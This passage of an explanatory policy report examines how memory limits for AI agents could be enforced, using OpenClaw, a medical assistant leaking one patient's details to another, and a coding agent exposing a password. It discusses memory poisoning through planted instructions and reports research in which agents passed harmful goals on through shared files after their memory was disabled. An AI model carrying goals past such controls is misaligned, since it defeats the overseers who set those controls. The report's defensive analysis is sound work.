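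An agent could do the same without being asked. It might put Tom's details in the description of a calendar event, add a comment to a program or email itself a list of unfinished jobs. It can also reread the original source, as with the email about Tom's surgery, and write the note again. Even if the law covered all cross-session state, a regulator would struggle to tell a handbook for Nadia from a note the agent had left for itself, because the same document could serve as both.

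The law could distinguish between deliberate and automatic restoration. When Nadia uploads a handbook, she has at least decided that she still needs it. But the limit achieves nothing if her assistant exports its memory on day 89 and imports it again on day 91. A rule could forbid providers from offering automatic restoration as a feature, and an auditor could detect it by reading the product's code or using the product for three months.

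Deliberately restoring information is still somewhat risky, because the handbook could bring back a planted instruction along with the facts Nadia wants. The assistant should treat an uploaded document as information to consider, with no authority to approve payments or change its instructions.

### Agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw has no central store of memories that a regulator could inspect. It is open source, so anyone can read and change its code. Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* explains that people connect the program to their messaging apps and let it read files and control a web browser. OpenClaw can use an outside company's model or one that runs on the owner's machine.

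OpenClaw spread quickly in 2026, and by April it claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* reports that SecurityScorecard, a security company, found at least 220,000 OpenClaw installations that their owners had exposed through poor configuration. Some had access to their owners' emails, wallets and credit cards. An agent with that much access can do more damage than a chatbot, though OpenClaw has far fewer users than ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions.

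OpenClaw's plain-text notes would make a voluntary limit fairly easy to apply. Each daily file has the date in its name, so a short program could delete those more than 90 days old. The file about the user is harder to limit by age, because OpenClaw's *Memory overview* recommends writing the user's preferences as current instructions, without dates. A program could check when the file last changed, but not how old a particular line was.

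The order of deletion also matters. OpenClaw's reset command clears the search index and other derived data but keeps the memory files, and a second command rebuilds the index from them. Someone who ran only the reset might think the agent's memory was gone, although its notes were still on the disk. Importing notes from another agent can create more copies, because OpenClaw first makes a backup and preserves any files it overwrites.

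An owner can evade a limit on an agent that runs on their own machine. Under a 90-day limit, for example, they could copy the notes to another folder on day 89 and put them back on day 91, or remove the expiry feature from the code. To catch them, a regulator would have to search private computers, which would be disproportionate for notes on routine matters such as catering.

### Warnings from China and Europe

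Authorities have mostly responded with security warnings. On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*. It advised people and organisations not to use OpenClaw and similar tools on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* adds that the authority reminded organisations of its powers under the GDPR, which allows regulators to suspend processing or impose fines.

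In March, China's national cybersecurity response team, CNCERT, issued an urgent warning about OpenClaw's weak default settings and the extensive permissions people give it. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) says CNCERT's warning described serious risks to sectors such as finance and energy. Gizmodo reports that Chinese regulators were also looking for ways to introduce protections. CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* says Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a similar statement about the permissions agents request.

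These warnings may persuade a bank to keep OpenClaw off its computers, but they focus on access and security and don't limit how long the agent can remember. The GDPR exempts household activities, so its powers also apply more clearly to a business than to somebody who uses OpenClaw at home.

### Who could still influence a locally run agent?

**Model providers.** An OpenClaw user using a hosted model sends the provider part of the agent's memory at the start of each session. The provider could look for old notes in that text, but it can't tell whether a sentence about Tom came from a year-old file or whether Nadia typed it that morning. It could accept requests only from approved agent software that deletes old notes, but a user might modify OpenClaw to pass as an approved version. Checking for old notes would also mean reading every customer's notes, which conflicts with the rule's aim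 of protecting privacy.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken this pressure further. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta released an open model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers. Someone with that equipment could run both the agent and its model without sending any data to a provider. A later law could not stop the model from working on machines that already have it.

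Open weights also cross borders easily. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released. A US law could still regulate Cursor, because Cursor sells the finished product in the US. The law would have much less effect on an American who downloaded Kimi and used it with OpenClaw at home. A memory limit should therefore apply to whoever sells or operates the agent, wherever the model comes from.

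**Cloud hosts.** Some people run agents on rented servers, and the host can suspend a server that breaks its rules. Suspension is useful after an agent has caused harm, but hosts are less useful for finding old notes, because they would have to search their customers' disks, which the customers could encrypt. Security scans can find agents exposed to the internet, but they don't show how long those agents keep their memories.

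**App stores and websites.** An app store could refuse to list an assistant that lacks a working expiry setting, but this wouldn't affect people who download OpenClaw's code directly. Websites can also set conditions. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the site introduced terms that make users solely responsible for what their agents do, Gizmodo reports. That gives owners a reason to be careful, but Moltbook cannot see the agents' notes.

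An employer has much more control. It can block OpenClaw on work computers, or install it with a program that deletes old files and prevents employees from changing the settings. It can also inspect the memory folder without searching anyone's home. A business may have to answer for its agents under data protection law, so an auditor could ask it for proof of compliance. These controls don't cover an employee who forwards work emails to an agent at home.

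**Default settings.** OpenClaw consolidates notes into long-term memory unless the owner turns this off. A law could require agents to come with the feature off and a 90-day expiry on. Anyone could check this by reading the published code or installing the program. Owners could reverse both settings in minutes, but many probably wouldn't bother, especially if the agent worked well enough. Somebody could also publish a version without the limit, so the rule would mainly affect people with no strong preference.

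An agent with no owner and its own money would escape most of this pressure, but its host could still shut it down while it depended on a single server.

### What a regulator could confirm

The table sets out what a regulator could check for each kind of limit, and what it would have to take on trust.

| Limit | What the regulator could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is off by default | The settings in a new installation | Nothing, though users can turn memory on |
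| An assistant can't use facts more than 90 days old | Whether test accounts can retrieve old facts | That other accounts work the same way |
| A provider deletes old notes and summaries | Its databases, indexes, backups and encryption keys | That it has no other copies |
| A provider doesn't train on old notes | The dates in its training records | That the records are complete |
| A model has unlearned a conversation | The internal numbers of the old and new models | That customers use the model it checked |
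| People delete the notes on their own machines | Almost nothing | The owners |

Only the first two checks work without the provider's cooperation. For the second, a regulator could open ordinary accounts under invented names, tell each assistant a unique fact and ask about it 91 days later. A correct answer would prove the provider had broken the rule. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the search might have missed a fact still in storage. The accounts would have to look like any others. Zhou and colleagues' filter worked because the images the auditor would submit were known in advance.

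The next three checks require an inspector with legal authority to enter the company's systems. Surprise visits would help, since a company with a month's notice could move files. The law could also make an executive sign a statement that no other copies exist, as the FTC did with Everalbum. A signed statement isn't proof, but it makes lying riskier, particularly if engineers who know the truth can report it safely.

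For locally run agents, it is more practical to limit things that somebody else controls. If Nadia's supplier ends every login after 30 days, an old password in her agent's notes stops working, whichever model the agent uses and whoever wrote its software. Her bank could require a new approval for each payment over €200, even if the agent remembers that she once allowed payments up to €500. Both can enforce these rules without reading the agent's memory, but the rules would not stop the agent from telling a stranger about Tom's surgery.

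## How would different memory rules work on the same agent?

To protect private information, a law might also need rules for the memory itself. The medical assistant that Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe is a good test case. Suppose Patient A emails her doctor's practice about her diabetes treatment, and the assistant saves a note about her drugs, the nausea they cause and her family's history of heart disease. Later, Patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication, and the assistant includes some of Patient A's details in its reply. But the note also has a proper use, because six weeks after her first email Patient A will write that "it's no better", and the assistant will need the note to connect "it" to the nausea.

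Nobody has tested all five rules (no memory, expiry, separated memory, human approval and safety testing) on one such assistant. The conclusions about Patients A and B are therefore inferences from how each rule works, and the figures come from tests of other agents. The inferences also assume that the assistant can open only the current patient's medical record. If it could search everyone's records, it could make the same mistake without any saved notes.

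### No memory between sessions

If each email starts a new session, the assistant knows nothing about Patient A when Patient B writes, so it can't make this mistake. But the rule would have to define a session, because if a practice kept one open all day, the assistant could still mix up two patients who wrote that day.

The assistant also wouldn't understand Patient A's second email. Staff would have to find the first one or ask her what she meant. If 15 emails a day depend on an earlier exchange and each takes two minutes to sort out, the practice loses half an hour a day. Compliance is easy to check by giving the assistant an invented fact in one session and confirming that the fact is gone from storage by the next.

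Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *HEAMS*, using a framework for testing memory systems. They gave an agent 729 invented tasks that involved writing an email or chat message. Its memory held some details that were suitable for the recipient and some that weren't. Without memory, the agent leaked something unsuitable in 3% of tasks, but only 34% of its messages were helpful. Across five memory systems, it leaked something unsuitable in 58% to 72% of tasks, and 75% to 95% of its messages were helpful.

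The agent with no memory did slightly better than all five, with 33% of its messages both helpful and free of leaks, against 31% for the best of the five. That isn't a reason for a practice to prefer a stateless agent, because the measure counts useless replies and leaks alike, and they are different kinds of failure. Another model judged the messages, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against people's.

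### Expiry after twelve hours or thirty days

Under a twelve-hour limit, the period in New York's chatbot law, the software would delete the note at 9pm on Monday. The assistant could still leak it if Patient B writes at 3pm that day, but not if Patient B writes on Tuesday. A thirty-day limit leaves Patient A exposed for a month, and probably for much longer. Diabetes is a long-term condition, so she may email every few weeks. Each email could produce a new note with its own thirty days, so the patients who write most often would benefit least from the limit.

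Both limits would delete the original note before Patient A's second email. The twelve-hour limit would also disrupt ordinary conversations that continue the next morning, while the thirty-day limit would mostly affect slow ones.

Expiry is easy to run, because a scheduled program can do the deleting. An inspector could check the dates on the notes and a log of deletions, but would also have to check summaries, as the deletion tests in *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) show.

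Some software bases expiry on use as well as age. Suresh Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, describe a program that applies rules to an agent's memory from outside the model. It estimates how retrievable each memory still is:

R = 1 ÷ (1 + 19t ÷ 9S)

Here t is the time since the agent last used the memory, and S is the memory's stability, which grows with successful use. When the program cleans up, it deletes memories with R below 0.3 and can merge those between 0.3 and 0.7 into lasting facts. If Patient A's note had a stability of 30 days, the program could merge it from about day 6 and delete it from about day 33. But if the assistant used the note in its reply to Patient B, the program would count this as a successful use and keep the note longer, making the same mistake more likely to happen again.

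MemArchitect's test results are mixed. Using the model Llama-3.1-8B, MemArchitect answered 27% of questions about time correctly, compared with 72% for MemOS, a system that keeps everything. Its simple average across four types of question was 44%, compared with 57% for MemOS. The paper reports an overall gain of about seven points, but this includes results from another model, where MemArchitect beat a different system. The features most relevant to safety, such as a filter for malicious text, were only planned.

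### A separate memory for each patient

With separated memory, the software opens only Patient B's notes when Patient B writes. It keeps Patient A's note, so the assistant can use it when she writes again six weeks later. This prevents the error with the least loss of useful work, as long as the software correctly identifies which patient an email concerns.

It isn't always obvious which patient an email is about. A husband and wife may share an email address, or a mother may write about her son. In one of the invented messages that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used, a pharmacy asks about a possible duplicate prescription for Michelle Thomson and also mentions Michael Thompson's heart treatment. An assistant that could read only one patient's notes would see only half of the problem. The practice would need staff to handle such emails, or a way to open two memories for one task. It would also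 need a shared memory for facts that aren't about patients, such as a pharmacy's opening hours.

In its guidance on memory controls, Microsoft tells organisations to isolate memory by user, agent and customer organisation. But the practice has only one agent and one organisation, and the user is the receptionist, who deals with both patients. These divisions would therefore leave Patient A's and Patient B's notes together, as would the CNIL's suggestion of a separate memory for each agent. To keep the notes apart, a law would have to require memory to be separated by the person the information is about.

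Microsoft also advises isolating memories with fixed access controls rather than relying on instructions to the model. It recommends logging whenever an agent creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, along with the source and time. An inspector could then check whether the assistant had opened Patient A's notes while answering Patient B. The inspector could also plant a unique fact in the memory for one patient and try to retrieve it through the memory for another. Microsoft acknowledges that isolation makes systems more complex and that logs cost money and can conflict with privacy. It gives no test results for these controls.

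Other researchers have tested keeping users' memories separate. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues with invented users whose memories shared a pool. Dividing the pool, filtering it by owner, and checking who owned each result before the model saw it could each block leaks between users. *No Attacker Needed*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), also studies how ordinary information from one user can harm another when they share an agent's memory.

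Separation can also help within one person's memory. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* grouped memories by subject without removing any. Fixed categories reduced leaks between subjects in six of seven models, and categories that adapted to the memories reduced them in all seven.

A practice could instead keep all its notes together and have a model decide which ones the assistant may see. Goel and colleagues tested such a policy, in which a model released sensitive memories only if the task clearly needed them. It reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 58% to 32%, while the share of helpful messages fell only from 75% to 70%. Messages that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 31% to 46%. That is a large improvement for one person's assistant, but a practice could not accept a leak rate anywhere near 32%. The tests did not cover memory that several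 people share.

### Human approval before anything is stored

Approval would probably not prevent the error. The receptionist sees an accurate note about Patient A's treatment, decides it will be useful and approves it. Nothing on the screen suggests that the assistant will later use it to answer somebody else.

A prompt that shows how widely a memory will be shared might help. When GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, asks permission to store a memory, it shows whether only that user or every contributor to the project will see it, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026). If the medical assistant's prompt included the words "available when answering any patient", the receptionist might well refuse.

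The rule doesn't have to stop any useful work, but it takes time. Reviewing sixty notes a day at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, and the practice would lose any useful note that nobody got round to approving. A log of approvals shows that someone clicked a button, but not that they read the note.

Even that evidence depends on how the software works. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed format for agents' memory operations, a memory is stored in the database with a deletion mark, and approving it removes the mark. A strict law would forbid storing the text before approval. Everyone who uses the approval screen shares one access key, so a record of approvals would be poor evidence of who made each decision. Individual identities for reviewers are planned for a later version.

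Nobody seems to have measured how well human approval works for this purpose. Goel and colleagues list it as something their framework doesn't yet cover. Researchers have tested software that screens memories automatically, which could spare the receptionist much of the work.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 people what they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They drew up 15 categories from 179 incidents, including health, finances and negative self-image. They then built a program called FENCE. The user chooses categories once, and FENCE keeps any conversation that falls into them out of the assistant's memory. By default, it also deletes the conversation after 24 hours. The user can make exceptions.

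FENCE would suit Patient A if she were talking to her own assistant. At the practice, the health category would cover almost every conversation, so FENCE would be much like having no memory. Xu and colleagues point out that even an individual might want to exclude health in general but keep an allergy. Companies have started to set such rules themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that keeps subjects such as health and religion out of Claude's memory.

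In a test on 1,300 messages, the best model found 94% of the categories the researchers had assigned, but about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory system. Twelve found FENCE's behaviour easier to understand, and only three found the ordinary system's memory settings without help. Each person took part in a single session with prepared scenarios, so the results don't show whether people would keep using FENCE or how often they would need to correct it.

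Goel and colleagues tested a similar filter with twelve rules, such as "Do not retain the user's health information." At most 15 of 96 prohibited facts got through, but the system also failed to keep or find 164 of 1,056 permitted ones, which at the practice could include a patient's allergy.

Screening does more against memory poisoning. When the researchers planted malicious memories, the agent's answers followed them in 60% of cases without a filter, 15% with a filter before storage and 11% with a second filter at retrieval. These figures are less certain than they look, because in one of the six types of attack the question repeated the malicious text. Filters of this kind are also designed to catch suspicious material, so they're unlikely to catch Patient A's note, which isn't suspicious.

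Xu and colleagues want the system, rather than the model, to record what text triggered a rule, which category applied and what happened to the memory, because the model could invent a plausible explanation. Such a record would be better evidence than a click, but it would contain the information the user wanted to exclude, so it would have to go in an activity log that the assistant couldn't read.

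### A required safety test as memory grows

A law could let the developer design the memory and instead set a maximum failure rate for tests repeated as the memory grows. This would prevent the error only if the tests included a case like Patient B's and the developer then fixed the problem. The rule itself doesn't stop any useful work. But a developer might pass the tests by cutting the memory down to the latest few messages, and then the assistant would forget Patient A's nausea anyway.

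Requiring the test takes more work before release than the other rules do, and less afterwards. At 40 questions per stage, a test on the scale of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' needs about 800 answers for each memory design, plus answers without memory for comparison. People also have to check some of the automatic judge's verdicts.

Forty questions may be too few for a medical product. If 1% of emails like Patient B's caused a leak, a test with 40 of them would find no leaks about two times in three, since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67. The developer would need about 300 emails to have a 95% chance of finding at least one leak. Using emails that have already caused problems in other systems would help, but the results would be less representative of ordinary use.

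Only the rule requiring such a test would produce direct evidence of how the assistant behaves. That evidence applies only to the version tested, so the law would have to require a new test after a major update.

A developer who failed might add a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the assistant writes its reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that looks for mismatches between the people and details in a note and those in the email. It caught 97% of violations in the medical data, but judging by its combined score for catches and false alarms, roughly half of its warnings were wrong. After a warning, the software could remove the note, answer without memory or ask a member of staff, which could create a lot of work in a busy practice.

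### The same rules on a coding agent

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' other example involves only one user. A developer asks a coding agent to write a script that checks whether a service is working. The agent saves a note about how to run the check. When the developer asks for the check again in a later session, the agent follows its note and reveals a password.

Separated memory was the best rule for the two patients, but it does much less here because the note belongs to the right person and project. It could still keep out unrelated notes. In the OpenClaw tests, accumulating such notes made agents more likely to reveal credentials. Separated memory could also stop one developer's unsafe note from spreading to colleagues who share the project's memory.

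A stateless agent would have no note to follow. But if the script itself prints the password, it will still be there in the next session. Agents can also leave instructions in ordinary files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory, and some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files.

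The effect of an expiry rule depends on when the countdown starts. Copilot deletes stored facts and preferences that go unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory* page, but the 28 days may start again whenever it validates and uses one. If the team runs the check every morning, the unsafe note could last indefinitely, while the software would delete unused notes that were doing no harm. Deleting each note a fixed time after it was written would work better, though the agent might write the same note again.

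Checking a note's accuracy doesn't make it safe either. Copilot prompts its agent to compare each memory with the code it refers to before using it (GitHub, 2026). The health-check note would pass, because it describes the script correctly. If the developer noticed the problem and asked the agent to forget the note, the note might remain. Microsoft warns that in VS Code, its code editor, such a request only downvotes a memory stored in the cloud. Somebody has to delete the memory in GitHub's settings.

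Human approval might work if the developer noticed that the steps would print a password, but a note about a routine check is easy to approve without reading closely. Microsoft sensibly recommends blocking passwords from memory, but this note may contain only the steps that reveal a password, not the password itself.

The required test helps most, because planted passwords like those in the OpenClaw tests can reveal the leak directly. The fix may then be unrelated to memory, such as changing the script to hide passwords.

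| Rule | Leak from Patient A to Patient B | Unsafe coding note | Main cost | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | Prevents it | Helps unless the script itself is unsafe | Staff and users repeat themselves | Strong: nothing in storage |
| Expiry | Twelve hours prevents it from the next day; thirty days often doesn't | Helps little if use resets the clock | Loses slow conversations | Fair: dates and deletion logs |
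| Separated memory | Prevents it if the software identifies the patient | Helps little | Setting up and maintaining the divisions | Strong: access tests and logs |
| Human approval | Probably doesn't prevent it | Helps if the developer spots the danger | Staff time every day | Weak: a record of clicks |
| Safety test | Prevents it if the test finds it and the developer fixes it | Helps most | Hundreds of test answers for each version | Strong, but only for the version tested |
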